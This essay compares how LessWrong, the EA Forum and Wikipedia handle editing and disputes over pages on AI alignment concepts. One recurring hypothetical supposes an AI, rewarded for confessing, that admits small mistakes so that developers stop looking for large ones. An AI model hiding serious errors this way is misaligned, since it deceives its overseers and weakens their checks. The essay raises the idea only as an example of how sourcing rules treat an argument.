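The LessWrong team argues that lenses change what people do when they dislike a page, as a commenter explained under the announcement. A critic writes a new version in a separate tab instead of replacing the existing text and risking a fight with its author. The earlier version stays intact, and the new one can still find plenty of readers and become the main one if enough of them like it.

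Letting authors own their pages does seem to give experts more reason to write. An expert who would never spend a weekend on a Wikipedia article that others might revert could reasonably spend one on a lens. But authors still compete for the first tab by collecting likes from a forum's users, whose votes count for more if they already have high karma. An accurate, well-written lens could still come last if most of those users disagree with it.

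It is hard to say whether people have taken up the offer. LessWrong does not appear to have published a count of the lenses written since the import, though somebody could compile one from the pages' edit histories. Comments from the launch show interest, including from a reader who asked how to create a lens, but interest in the first week is poor evidence of what people did in the following year.

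Smaller criticisms have been awkward to make too. One reader wanted to argue with part of an Arbital page about instrumental goals, which an AI would pursue as steps toward something else. Clicking the comment button hid the article and brought up a prompt to discuss the wikitag or propose changes. Someone replied that the wording should probably change, but defended making comments less prominent on wiki pages because they go out of date. That may not matter much on a page that others can freely rewrite, but when the bar for edits is high, comments are one of the few ways to tell the next reader that a paragraph is wrong.

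### Gwern's shared entry with personal ones below

Gwern's 2024 proposal, made before the import, would have kept one text that everyone could edit. It began as a reply to Oliver Habryka, who leads LessWrong's team. Habryka wanted more writing on the site that people would keep updating, as Gwern does, instead of posts tied to their publication date. LessWrong had never really let users make personal wiki pages, mostly because readers would have had nowhere to find them.

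In *Proposal*, each topic has a consensus entry at the top, which works like a normal wiki page. Anyone can edit it and other editors can revert the changes, but nobody may push a minority view in it without qualification. Personal entries appear below it, each under its author's name. Only the author can edit a personal entry, which can explain the topic afresh, criticise the consensus entry or just list useful links. Other users can reply to it as they would to a comment. The site might order the entries by karma, but Gwern would hide the scores.

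On a page about corrigibility, the consensus entry could define the term and state which points researchers dispute. Yudkowsky could argue below it that corrigibility is an unnatural property to build into an AI, and a researcher who disagreed could answer in the next entry. Neither could change the other's words, and a reader who scrolled down would see both. If one of them wrote a paragraph that everybody accepted, somebody could copy it into the consensus entry.

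Gwern opened by warning that designs of this kind usually end up as a "ghost town". People who grow frustrated with Wikipedia's need for consensus keep founding wikis where everyone can have their own version of an entry. These wikis have so few active editors that splitting the work among parallel versions leaves every version thin, and the person who started each one soon abandons it. Gwern knew of no wiki without a consensus text that had really succeeded, and cited Arbital among the failures. Wikis that last tend to have a small core of dedicated editors, such as the super-fans who run a wiki about a television series or the moderators of a Reddit forum.

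I think Gwern's pattern is plausible but less conclusive than it sounds. Most of these wikis were also trying to compete with Wikipedia, which is enough to make a wiki fail however it handles disagreement. Arbital is especially unclear, because its mathematics section discouraged duplicate versions and still ran short of writers.

Gwern's answer to the warning was to make each contribution very small. Nobody would have to start a personal wiki, which can seem self-important. A user might link to a wiki page in one comment, add a two-line clarification to a personal entry the next week, and eventually have notes worth reading. Because the consensus entry works like an ordinary wiki page, the site would still be useful if hardly anyone wrote a personal one. The design is sensible for people who already comment on a forum every day, but it would do less to attract a sceptic who has no account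 there.

### When people divide up the subject differently

Habryka objected that the proposal assumed people would agree on what the pages should be about. Part of the appeal of a personal wiki is that its author can divide a subject into whatever concepts seem useful. In Habryka's experience, shared wikis thrive where the division is obvious and decay where people could reasonably divide the subject in many ways. A video game has enemies, levels and attack patterns because its programmers built it that way, so the fans who write its wiki know which pages to create.

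Alignment has no programmer to consult when researchers disagree about its concepts. Arbital has one page on the "nearest unblocked strategy", the next best plan an AI finds when its designers forbid one bad plan but don't think to forbid others like it. Another page covers "edge instantiation", where an AI's highest-scoring solution tends to be a weird extreme. A different researcher might put both under "specification gaming", a common name for AI behaviour that satisfies the wording of an objective but not its purpose. That researcher may think Yudkowsky's distinction is not worth making, and a personal entry below either of his pages would be an odd place to say so.

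Gwern replied that a personal entry does not need a consensus entry above it. For example, the alignment researcher Alex Turner could create a personal page called "Reward is not the optimization target", after Turner's argument that training an AI with rewards does not necessarily make it seek reward. The page could organise related posts and comments. If other people adopted the phrase, somebody could copy the page into a new consensus entry and leave the original as a historical record. An author's ownership would still have limits, because administrators might sometimes have to edit or delete the entries of users who had left or would not cooperate.

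This answers the part of the objection that concerns writers, since everyone gets a page for every concept they care about. Readers still have a problem. Two people who divide the subject differently will put their entries on different pages, so neither entry will appear below the other. Gwern's design would list the pages that link to each entry, which helps if the two authors have linked to each other's entries.

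Yudkowsky had raised a similar worry about Wikipedia in Arbital's appeal for investors, arguing that extra versions of a page are only useful if people can find them. Such pages have become easier to create on LessWrong since the import, because any user can start a wiki page for a concept that would make no sense as a tag on posts. At launch, however, only administrators could assign a page to a category in the index, so writers had little say in where readers would come across a new concept.

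## The case for open editing under Wikipedia's sourcing rules

An editorial board has to decide who counts as an expert, and a site that lets authors own their pages leaves readers to decide which author to trust. Wikipedia's editors try to avoid both decisions by arguing about what reliable sources have published.

Suppose two strangers are editing a passage on whether advanced AI would seek power. One agrees with Yoshua Bengio and the other with Yann LeCun. They will probably never agree on which man is the better judge, and neither knows the other's qualifications, but they can read the same journal article and check what it claims. If both accept that Wikipedia should report published views and attribute them, they can settle on a paragraph that describes the two positions, even though each editor still thinks half of it is mistaken.

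Readers who distrust the editors can follow the footnotes, and when an editor leaves, the next one can check the same sources. Requiring a source also makes it easy to deal with cranks. *Princ-wiki-a Mathematica* (Eppstein, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a guide to Wikipedia for mathematicians, mentions that editors have to delete claimed proofs of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. An editor can delete such a claim because no reliable source has published it, without having to find the error in the proof.

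### How the rules fit together

Wikipedia has three core policies on content: verifiability, no original research and neutral point of view.

Verifiability means that a reader could check any claim in a reliable published source. Wikipedia's no original research policy, as it stood in April 2024, listed the sources that are usually most reliable: refereed journals, university-press books, university textbooks, publications from respected publishing houses, and mainstream newspapers. As a rule of thumb, a publication is more reliable if more people check its facts and scrutinise its writing before publication. A forum post therefore ranks below a refereed paper, even if many people have read the post. Editors don't have to cite a source for the statement that Paris is the capital of France, because everybody knows that sources exist. But they can't include a claim that no reliable source has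 published, even if it is true.

The ban on original research covers new conclusions as well as new facts. If one source supports A and another supports B, an editor may not combine them to imply C unless a reliable source has already made that argument. The policy's example is a sentence stating that the United Nations aims to keep the peace, but that there have been 160 wars since its creation. This implies that the organisation has failed, while "only 160 wars" would imply that it has done well. Either wording adds the editor's own conclusion, even if both facts have good sources.

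Wikipedia's ban on original research limits editors more in alignment than in most subjects. A good survey of a young field often connects papers that don't cite each other, and Wikipedia editors can't make such a connection until someone else has published it. Luke Muehlhauser's planned AI risk wiki would have broken the rule on almost every page, because it would have consisted mostly of unpublished research.

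Neutral point of view means representing the views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Wikipedia calls the proportion requirement due weight. Eppstein and colleagues explain in their guide that editors do not have to write one bad thing for every good thing. Neutrality is needed even in mathematics, and the guide's example is Wikipedia's article on inter-universal Teichmüller theory, whose inventor claimed a proof that divided mathematicians.

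The policy quotes a test from Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, for deciding which views to include. An editor should be able to support a majority view from standard reference texts, and to name prominent people who hold a significant minority view. A view held by an extremely small minority does not belong in Wikipedia, whether or not it is true, except perhaps in a side article. LeCun's scepticism about AI risk passes this test easily, while an idea held by five researchers at one institute probably fails.

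Wikipedia therefore deliberately waits to cover new ideas, which is a serious drawback in a field whose debates often begin on forums. The best defence of waiting is that a volunteer without expertise cannot tell those five researchers from a hundred other small groups who are equally confident.

Whether a subject gets its own article depends on its notability. For a mathematical concept, Eppstein and colleagues suggest the minimum might be publications by several unconnected groups of authors. A concept that falls short may still deserve a sentence in a broader article.

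Finally, under Wikipedia's ownership of content policy, nobody owns an article. Even someone who wrote every word of a page cannot stop others from changing it, and an organisation cannot dictate what the article about it says. The policy allows "stewardship", in which editors who know a subject watch its articles and undo changes they think harmful, but these editors are expected to give reasons, such as that an edit misstates a source. An editor who keeps reverting changes merely as "unnecessary" may be treating the page as private property.

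### From the talk page upwards

Editors should first take a disagreement to the article's talk page, where they discuss its text. If the few people there cannot agree, one of them can open a request for comment, which invites editors from across the site to answer a specific question. The request usually stays open for about a month. An editor who took no part in the discussion often closes it by judging which arguments best fit Wikipedia's policies, so the view with the most votes may not prevail.

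Arbitration comes last and deals only with how editors behave. The Arbitration Committee, which editors elect, can ban someone from a subject or from the whole site. The Signpost (2017), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported on two people in positions of trust who had become involved in paid editing. The community banned one. The other case went to the committee and to public noticeboards, where at least three administrators wanted the person to give up administrator powers or lose them.

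No official has the last word on content, so two determined camps can keep arguing as long as both stay polite. A request for comment helps only if enough outsiders care about the question.

Editors can also settle some disputes in advance by deciding which sources are reliable. In 2017 they decided to stop citing the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, because of its poor fact-checking. In *Reliable Sources*, a critical essay on one influential Wikipedia editor, TracingWoodgrains argued that people can win later fights over articles by persuading the community to declare their opponents' sources unreliable. This is the most serious objection to the claim that authority rests in sources rather than people, because people choose the sources. The choice is at least public, and it applies to every article. How often it has tilted coverage of disputed subjects is an empirical question.

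### What experts may do

Credentials do not settle an argument on Wikipedia. Eppstein and colleagues, three of whom are professors, warn that experts will not automatically get respect, though other editors value people who know which references to consult and how to summarise them. An expert might innocently say "I'm an expert on the subject" and offer to review other people's suggestions, but Wikipedia's ownership policy lists this kind of statement as a warning sign when it comes with stubborn reverting.

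Experts are still better at noticing mistakes. Only a specialist is likely to spot that a page on corrigibility cites a result about a different property, but anyone can then confirm that the source does not support the sentence. The specialist therefore doesn't have to prove any qualifications to get the page corrected.

The rules are stricter about experts' own work. Studying a subject professionally is not in itself a conflict of interest. Editors may cite themselves, but they should not give their own work undue weight. Eppstein and colleagues think it is generally a bad idea to write about one's own research, and suggest explaining the background a student would need to understand it. A researcher who thinks an article should mention a particular paper can ask other editors to add it, although this reveals the identity of anyone who edits under a pseudonym.

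Wikipedia usually excludes self-published sources, but it makes an exception for established experts whose work in the field has already appeared through independent publishers. The exception does not cover claims about other living people. To apply it, editors have to agree that the author is an expert, which is the question the sourcing rules were supposed to avoid.

The terms of use of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, also require paid editors to disclose their employer, client and affiliation (standard warning reproduced in The Signpost, 2023). Paid editors should normally propose changes on the talk page and let somebody else make them. An AI company's employee who edits the article on the company's safety method as part of the job is a paid editor, even if the edits are accurate.

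### One argument from a forum

A hypothetical alignment researcher, Dana, has written a forum post arguing that rewarding an AI for confessing its mistakes will teach it to confess small ones so that developers stop looking for large ones. The post is popular, but no other source has discussed it. Dana wants to add its argument to Wikipedia's article on AI alignment.

Dana's citation fails on verifiability because nobody checked her post before she published it, although readers can confirm that she made the argument. If she has refereed papers on the same subject, she can appeal to the exception for experts. Editors might then accept the post as a source for some uncontroversial background, such as how developers reward confessions. They would probably still want an independent source for any new argument she makes.

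Dana could drop the post and build the argument from published work. One paper finds that models confess more when developers reward confession, and another finds that people check less carefully after a confession. If she summarizes each finding in a sentence and then adds a conclusion based on both, each summary has a good source, but the conclusion is original research unless one of the papers states it.

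Attributing the argument by name ("Dana has argued that...") would make the sentence accurate. Including it would still give the argument undue weight, because the article covers a whole field and so far only one person holds this view in print. A separate article on the idea would fail on notability, because even a thousand votes on a forum are not independent coverage. Dana also has a conflict of interest, so she should suggest the sentence on the talk page. The ban on original research does not apply there, but talk pages are for discussing the article's text, not for debating whether AIs really would confess strategically.

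Now suppose that a refereed journal publishes the argument, and a major newspaper later runs a story on it.

| Rule | After the journal paper | After the newspaper story |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Readers can check the argument in a reliable source | They can also check how other people responded |
| No original research | Editors can describe the argument but not assess it themselves | Editors can report assessments that the story quotes |
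| Due weight | Still weak, as one paper among thousands | Stronger, because outsiders thought it worth discussing |
| Notability | Not enough for a separate article | Probably still not enough without more independent coverage |
| Conflict of interest | Dana should still ask someone else to add it | No change |
| Ownership | Others can rewrite or remove the sentence | No change |

A newspaper article can show that an argument has attracted attention, but the reporter may get the technical part wrong, so careful editors would cite the journal for what Dana argued. A review article by other researchers would be better than either, since specialists would have understood the argument and thought it mattered. If the newspaper also quoted a sceptic, editors might add the sceptic's objection after the sentence Dana wanted.

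In 2023, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, written for LessWrong, tried to explain why training a chatbot to play a helpful character might make the opposite character easier to bring out. The effect is named after a Nintendo villain. *Wired* published an essay about it that May, and *Fortune* published *Will A.I. go rogue like Waluigi from Mario Bros* (Bove, 2023) two days later. By 2024 Wikipedia had an article on the effect, which cited both magazines and a paper from an academic symposium. Magazine coverage is evidence that people are discussing an idea, which is what notability measures, but it is poor evidence that the idea is correct. I suspect an equally good argument with a duller name would have taken much longer to get a Wikipedia article.

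### Rewriting the article on AI alignment

In August 2020 the AI researcher Sören Mindermann, editing as SoerenMind, proposed a new Wikipedia article on AI alignment. The existing article, "AI control problem", focused on superintelligence. According to Wikipedia's *Talk:AI alignment*, Mindermann disclosed an affiliation with a machine-learning group at Oxford and past work with academic AI safety groups, and asked three regular editors for their views.

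The editors were welcoming. One warned that conference proceedings, forum papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) might not be good enough sources for a new page. Another, Rolf H Nelson, noted that Wikipedia encourages experts to contribute if they avoid citing themselves and have no financial conflict. The editors steered Mindermann towards improving the existing pages, which were already short of good material. One editor had tried to explain iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI with the help of weaker AI systems, and had looked for sources without success.

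Nelson also worked out how to apply the exception for self-published experts to a preprint on reward modelling, a way of training AI from human feedback. Editors could cite it for uncontroversial information because its authors were acknowledged experts, and could use its section on other researchers' approaches. But they needed an independent source for the authors' own approach. Dana later ran into this distinction, which lets editors learn from a preprint without promoting the work it presents.

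Mindermann posted a draft in January 2021 and waited for comments. Nelson approved it, but wanted to add or restore views from outside the field, such as "just unplug it" and Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Hours later another editor, David Gerard, objected that the article relied on many preprints that had not been peer-reviewed, which made it seem "puffed-up". He wanted the claims better sourced or removed.

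Mindermann removed many of the preprints, along with claims that depended on them, and thanked Gerard for improving the article. Mindermann kept others, arguing that some of the field's most respected papers had only ever appeared as preprints. One was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Mindermann described as the most cited paper in the field. Each preprint that Mindermann kept had an independent source beside it or in the same paragraph. Mindermann also appealed to expertise again, pointing out that the preprints' authors were leading researchers at leading groups.

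The rules worked well here. Gerard did not need to know much about alignment to see the problem, and Mindermann could fix it without persuading Gerard that AI was dangerous.

They worked less well on the sceptical material. Mindermann had deleted two passages, and Nelson, who admitted to possible bias as their likely author, asked other editors for their opinions. Mindermann was willing to let a third party decide about one passage and thought the article already covered the substance of the other. No third party answered in that discussion. The next comment, two years later, was about whether Gary Marcus was still a sceptic. Open editing depends on disinterested editors joining such discussions, and a technical article may attract very few.

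Mindermann proposed a larger rewrite in June 2022, after the article had taken its present name, and announced the result on LessWrong in *Wikipedia as an introduction to the alignment problem* (2023). The contributors included Richard Ngo, Mantas Mazeika, two people from the Center for AI Safety, a copy editor and other Wikipedia editors. The article had had about 20,000 unique readers in the previous month, and Bengio had cited it. Mindermann preferred Wikipedia to a blog because readers find it more credible, and to a paper because it can include videos. But most readers spend less than a minute on the page, so Mindermann asked future editors to keep it short.

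One commenter thought the article was a great achievement but expected trouble if alignment became controversial. The commenter estimated a 70% chance that the subject would then attract at least one determined opponent, and a 70% chance that such an opponent would make sustained efforts on less-watched articles, so the chance of both was about 49%. The commenter advised putting links to good explanations in the footnotes, since citations tend to survive even when the text around them changes.

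The LessWrong post *Mech interp wiki page and why you should edit Wikipedia* (2025) announced that its two writers had created the first Wikipedia article on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. It encouraged readers to write more articles as a low-effort way to build the field. A commenter warned that a crowd of enthusiasts might break Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest rules, or appear to, and provoke a backlash.

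Gerard then cited the post on the article's talk page, under a heading about bad sourcing and conflicts of interest. A researcher who had written much of the article reported that editors were removing some of that material because it cited preprints, including highly cited ones, and that they now felt more inclined to write something separate. Mindermann had cleared the plan with Wikipedia's editors before recruiting help, which probably made a difference. Both articles faced the same sourcing problem, which will recur as long as alignment researchers publish much of their best work without peer review.

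### Paying for articles

Vipul Naik tried to speed up the writing of Wikipedia articles by paying people to write them, and also wrote some directly. Many were on charities and global health. According to *Looking for Wikipedia article writers*, Naik had created pages for three of the four top charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and had funded Issa Rice's page on the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker. Naik argued that such pages were often more neutral than the organisations' own websites and gave more information in less space. Naik also kept public lists of the pages.

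Recruiting was difficult even with pay. In *Sponsored Wikipedia editing*, Naik recalls that a group of high-school students worked on articles one summer but did not continue, and that an appeal for global health writers in December 2016 brought in nobody new. The programme ended abruptly in March 2017 after it caused controversy among Wikipedia's editors, who discussed it on the conflict-of-interest and administrators' incidents noticeboards. In the comments on *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum*, the person who posted the announcement later wrote that Naik's top editor had been banned and that Wikipedia had frozen the whole programme.

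Naik aimed to produce neutral, well-sourced pages, which was close to Wikipedia's own aim. But volunteers have to check whether a sponsor's interests have shaped a page, and dozens of sponsored pages can arrive faster than they can do this. The sponsor also chooses the subjects. A set of individually fair articles on the charities that one movement admires could still make that movement more prominent.

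Wikipedia's rules limit what an alignment charity can do there. AISafety.info could pay its writers and publish whatever its own reviewers approved. If a funder hired the same people to write for Wikipedia, the writers would have to disclose the arrangement, and volunteer editors could delete their work.

### A specialist wiki or a sceptical audience

An anonymous commenter on *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum* asked why the effective altruism movement didn't add its ideas to Wikipedia instead, which would reach more people and force the movement to engage with opposing views. When somebody suggested that some subjects might not meet Wikipedia's notability rules, the commenter called this about "90% feature, 10% bug". The entries most likely to go stale on a specialist wiki would be those that no outsider had found worth covering. And if the movement wanted the wider world to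 take its concepts seriously, it would have to convince outsiders sooner or later.

Pablo Stafforini, who had received a grant to write the wiki's first articles, disagreed. Stafforini had edited Wikipedia on and off for 17 years, and had spent a few months trying to add effective altruist ideas there before starting the new wiki, but was disappointed with the outcome. Stafforini also rejected Wikipedia's notability standards as a test of what the new wiki should cover, arguing that they reflected a "deletionist" philosophy with no plausible justification. Even if the standards suited a general encyclopedia, Stafforini thought they made little sense for a specialist one, whose readers want to look up subjects that few other people care about.

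Another commenter doubted both of the anonymous commenter's arguments. They said that "patient philanthropy", the idea of investing money now to give more away later, had too little outside coverage for a Wikipedia article but was unlikely to go out of date. They also argued that people mostly make an idea notable by publishing papers, founding organisations and getting press coverage before anyone can write the Wikipedia article, and that a specialist wiki could help them do this.

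The announcement also gave other reasons for a separate wiki. The Centre for Effective Altruism could pay writers on its own site and add features that suited its readers. Newcomers often found Wikipedia intimidating, and its editors were not accountable to the movement. A specialist wiki could also have a page on Russia that covered only what mattered to its readers.

The anonymous commenter conceded that it was "quite telling" that such an experienced editor had tried Wikipedia first and given up, but still saw easy gains there, including an article on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Stafforini thought that working full-time to improve Wikipedia's coverage was one of the most useful things a capable member of the movement could do, and he was helping to write a guide for people who wanted to try.

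Outside standards can also stop a small group from treating a field it hopes to establish as one that already exists. In a comment on the 2025 post about mechanistic interpretability, a researcher advised against a Wikipedia article on their own field, agent foundations, which is the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. The researcher had considered writing a review article but concluded that too few people meant the same thing by the term, so any encyclopedia page would just be one person's opinion of what the field ought to be. A specialist wiki would probably have accepted the page.

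People who read alignment forums come across terms, such as "nearest unblocked strategy", that no newspaper or journal has explained. They want a definition right away, but Wikipedia's editors are right to make them look for it elsewhere.

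## The case for forum editing with staff having the final say

LessWrong's wiki does not require outside sources, so it can define terms like "nearest unblocked strategy", and a reader who comes across the term in a LessWrong post can hover over a link to the wiki to read the definition.

People who use a term in their own arguments usually know what they mean by it. *Quick guide to tagging*, an introduction for LessWrong's users, recommends pages for concepts distinctive to the community, such as "Moloch", a name for competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value. A dictionary won't explain this meaning, so a journalist who wanted to define it would have to ask the people who write about it. Those people are also likely to be the first to notice when a term goes out of use.

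Forum editing also lets researchers publish original ideas immediately. Dana, the hypothetical researcher, could not put her theory about AI confessions on Wikipedia without a reliable source, but she could start a LessWrong page on it the day she thought of it. There she could combine the findings of two papers and draw her own conclusion. No referee would have checked it, but people reading about a young field often want to know what researchers suspect as well as what they have published.

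The forum's posts also supply the wiki with readers and material. Each post shows its tags, so a reader can reach the definition of a topic in one click. The tag page lists posts on the topic below the definition, so an editor can see what people have written since the last revision. LessWrong's older wiki was on a separate site and lacked this connection. In 2020 it still had about two thousand page views a day but far less activity than the forum, so the staff began moving its pages to the forum. According to *Latest and Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates*, more than 500 pages were moved, and cleaning them up took dozens of hours.

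A forum can let almost anyone edit if its staff can overrule any editor. LessWrong tells hesitant users that the staff's review should reassure them, since somebody will fix or delete a bad tag. Staff can also end a dispute by hearing both sides and choosing a wording, whereas two determined camps can argue over a Wikipedia article for years.

### LessWrong's rules for tags

LessWrong's tagging rules, published in July 2020, let any user create a wikitag, edit its description, apply it to any post, and vote on whether a post belongs under it. The staff decide disputes and review every new tag, changing or deleting those that duplicate another tag, break the site's conventions or aren't very good.

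As a rule of thumb, a tag should have three high-quality posts, preferably by two or more authors. It should not apply to hundreds of posts, because then it would not help readers find anything. The staff may reject a tag on a heated political subject even if LessWrong has posts about it.

A tag's name matters almost as much as its description, because many people apply a tag after reading only its name. In *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread*, where users and staff discussed individual tags, a staff member complained that people were applying "Biology" to anything that involved a living system, even if no biologist would care. The rules therefore recommend names that most people would search for, such as "Emotions" instead of "Affect".

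At first, moderators also graded each page A, B, C or "stub", or flagged it as a problem. Users could argue for a better grade but not award one. The grades measured neglect as much as quality, so a page on a central topic had to be better than one on an obscure topic to earn the same grade. This confused the volunteers, and LessWrong soon replaced the grades with flags for particular jobs, such as writing a description or updating an old one. Users can set and remove these flags. They seem more useful than grades because the next editor can see what needs to be done.

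The early disputes were mild. One user thought the tag for "logical induction", a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, was too narrow for some of the posts under it. The user created a second tag for "logical uncertainty", the general problem. A staff member offered to delete the first tag and redirect its address to the second. The user explained that the site needed both, and the staff member apologised for the misunderstanding and offered to help sort the posts. If the staff had deleted the first tag without asking, LessWrong would have lost a distinction that mattered to the people who use these terms.

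Users also disagreed about names, as they have since with other pages, such as the one on the paperclip maximizer. One user named a tag "Coalitional Instincts" rather than "Tribalism" because the name covered the underlying psychology as well as hostility between groups. Another participant guessed that the unfamiliar name would cut the tag's readership by a factor of two to five, and the creator accepted "Tribalism". In the same thread, a staff member called the team the "final arbiters" of tags but encouraged users to argue with its judgements.

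### How a relevance vote works

LessWrong users vote on a post's relevance to a tag separately from its quality. *Tag Relevance Systems (Feedback Requested)*, a post from the system's trial period, explains why, using Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" as an example. The essay is popular and touches on economics, so ranking posts by karma might put it first on the economics page, even though other posts have much more to do with the subject.

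Applying a tag counts as a vote for the post's relevance, and the post keeps the tag as long as the votes add up to more than zero. Votes have the same weight as the user's votes on posts and comments, so they grow stronger with karma. Suppose an established user applies the "corrigibility" tag to a post, and three other people disagree:

| Vote | Total | Does the post keep the tag? |
|---|---|---|
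| +6 | 6 | Yes |
| −2 | 4 | Yes |
| −2 | 2 | Yes |
| −3 | −1 | No |

It took three people to overrule one. If each objector's vote had been worth only one point, it would have taken six.

The total also sets the order of posts on the tag's page. *Tag Relevance Systems* admitted that this often works badly when only a couple of people have voted, and expected at least half of all tag pages to attract few voters. Somebody who tags many posts at once can't rank them properly either, because each user can cast only a small vote or a big one. People may also vote against a post because its score is too high, then have to come back and change their vote when the score falls.

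LessWrong kept adding up votes instead of adopting the proposed alternative, in which users would sort posts into five levels of relevance. The median vote would decide each post's level, and karma would set the order within a level. Votes from users with more karma would still carry more weight. If the first user in the example above voted "top" and the next two voted "low", the first user would have 6 of the 10 points, so the weighted median would be "top". The result would change only when the fourth user voted "low", giving that level 7 of 13 points. The new system would have made it easier to express an opinion, but established users would have kept their advantage.

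The staff occasionally override a vote, for example when they split a tag in two. Relevance votes also don't affect a tag's description, so if a newcomer rewrites the definition of corrigibility, even the user with the most karma can't use a relevance vote to stop it.

### Karma for edits, then likes for pages

In 2020, LessWrong users who improved a description could post about it in the discussion thread, where the staff promised karma for good work. In 2021 the site made this automatic by letting users vote on each edit and counting the votes towards the editor's karma. It also began listing a page's contributors in order of the karma they had earned there, and readers could hover over a name to see which passages that person had written. Users could also vote on edits imported from the old wiki, including one from twelve years earlier.

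The team wrote in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* in 2025 that this "didn't quite work out", but did not say why. A likely reason is that few readers look at a page's edit history, so an editor's reward depended mostly on other editors. The team also explained that even a successful version would not have shown readers which pages were good. The named likes that replaced it, which rank pages in the index, give nobody karma.

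Likes are more useful to readers than to editors. If somebody corrects a wrong sentence on a popular page, the page keeps its likes and the correction earns nothing. But likes avoid the temptation to make many showy changes, which karma for each edit could create. In 2025, LessWrong also added reactions to individual passages, so a reader can now mark a doubtful sentence without rewriting it.

### Stricter rules on the EA Forum

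The EA Forum copied LessWrong's combination of tags and wiki pages, and anyone with an account can edit its EA Wiki. The announcement, *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum*, told users who noticed an obvious problem to assume they were right and fix it. But the EA Forum wanted its pages to sound like an encyclopedia.

Stafforini, the EA Wiki's paid lead editor, wrote its *Style Guide* in 2021, drawing heavily on Wikipedia's style manual. The guide rules out the first and second person, value judgements, irony and humour. On controversial subjects, editors should summarise each side's views and evidence fairly without choosing between them.

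LessWrong's rules allow an encyclopedic tone but invite editors to experiment. Editors may write as they would speak, without making every sentence as defensible as Wikipedia requires. LessWrong's list of recommended Arbital pages, for instance, calls corrigibility "an unnatural property to build into an agent". An editor on the EA Forum would have to write that Yudkowsky considers it unnatural and explain why other researchers disagree.

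Nathan Young took this freedom further in *Improving the LessWrong Wiki* (2022), a wiki page that was openly a personal wish list. Young called it a deliberate subversion of the wiki, told readers to edit it as if it were their own, and said that edit wars are sometimes good. One wish was for disputed changes to appear beside the text, like comments, so readers could see a disagreement before anyone settled it.

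A personal voice can be more honest than a neutral one, because "I think" marks a claim as opinion. It works less well on a shared page, where after a few edits readers may not know who "I" refers to. An encyclopedic tone is probably the better default for a disputed subject, as long as readers don't take it as proof that the page is fair.

The EA Forum also differs from Wikipedia in its test for what counts as a fact. Its editors should not state as fact anything that a person with "reasonable epistemic standards" would dispute, or present a claim as mere opinion if no such person would dispute it. Wikipedia editors who disagree can check the sources, but EA Forum editors may first have to agree on whether Yann LeCun's doubts about AI risk meet reasonable standards, which is close to what they were already arguing about.

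The EA Forum has become stricter about new pages. In 2023 the EA Wiki still described its approach as "inclusionist" and suggested that a topic was probably worth a page if it would suit three existing posts. Under the current rules, a topic should be a central theme of three posts by different authors, not counting the page's creator. The staff vet every new topic and warn that they often reject pages meant to establish a new term.

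Dana's page would fail this test, because her own post doesn't count and nobody else has written about the idea. The EA Forum has in effect adopted a small notability rule that counts forum posts instead of newspaper and journal articles. The rule weakens the claim that a forum wiki can publish original ideas at once, but it sensibly protects against hundreds of pages that each define one person's favourite phrase. Dana would need three colleagues to write about her argument, which is much easier than getting it into a newspaper.

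Posts are easy to add to an existing page. The EA Wiki advises applying a tag if the topic is the main focus of at least one paragraph, or five sentences, in the post or its comments. A post that ignores an objection can therefore appear on the page about that objection if a commenter discusses it at that length. But a page can list posts without summarizing them well. In the replies to *Do you use the EA wiki?*, one reader liked having an overview and a list of posts together, while another wished they could trust the text as a broad summary of the posts under the tag.

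The early EA Wiki's *Effective Altruism Wiki FAQ* stated that the Forum team had the final say on all decisions, and expressed a hope to explore other ways of settling disputes. The 2023 text said much the same about the wiki's administrators. The current text no longer includes either statement. The staff presumably still decide, since they vet the topics, but a new editor would have to infer this.

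### Does karma reward agreement?

Critics of weighted voting argue that it favours people who already agree with the community. *Revisiting the karma system* reports that its author had published fewer than a dozen top-level posts on the EA Forum but already had a strong vote worth 5 points, and was on the way to having three to six times a beginner's voting power. The most active users tend to be the movement's most committed members, so they are also the most likely to share its assumptions.

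The forum's users debated this again in April 2025, in *Poll*. One commenter showed how a few strong votes could hide a post that most voters liked. LessWrong adds up relevance votes the same way, so a sceptical post could lose its AI risk tag despite majority support. Suppose nine people each vote +2 to keep the tag, and three established users cast strong votes of −9, −8 and −7 against it. The total is 18 − 24 = −6, so the post loses the tag even though three-quarters of the voters wanted to keep it.

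Toby Tremlett, who works on the EA Forum, replied that weighted voting helps make moderation sustainable there, and that karma correlates fairly well with good judgement about what belongs on the forum. Tremlett could imagine the system going wrong if high-karma users defended an old orthodoxy against newcomers, but had not seen this happen. LessWrong's staff have also argued that equal votes would let whoever turned up for a popular thread outvote the regulars. This is a real risk in alignment, where a widely shared post can attract hundreds of people new to the subject.

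But LessWrong's Oliver Habryka has described how weighted votes can mislead when few people vote. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), he wrote that about three replies into some arguments, nearly all the votes came from moderators and a very small group of highly active users. Authors could easily mistake those votes for the opinion of the whole site. Many tag pages also attract few voters, so they are probably open to the same distortion.

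The best reply is that votes determine which posts appear on a wiki page and in what order, but not what its text says. A sceptic with no karma can still add a paragraph, and the staff can restore a tag that a few people voted off unfairly. The commenter on the EA Forum also suggested letting at most a third of the votes on each side count as strong, to stop a few people from hiding a post. In the example above, the opponents' votes would then count as −9, −2 and −2, and the post would keep its tag with a total of +5.

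### What the staff have not written down

LessWrong's rules give the staff almost no guidance on how to use their final say. If two Wikipedia editors disagree about how much space an article should give to sceptics, either can cite the due weight rule, even against an administrator. A LessWrong editor has no such rule to cite and can only try to persuade the staff. The rules do mention that the site might create other ways to settle disputes if people used tags heavily.

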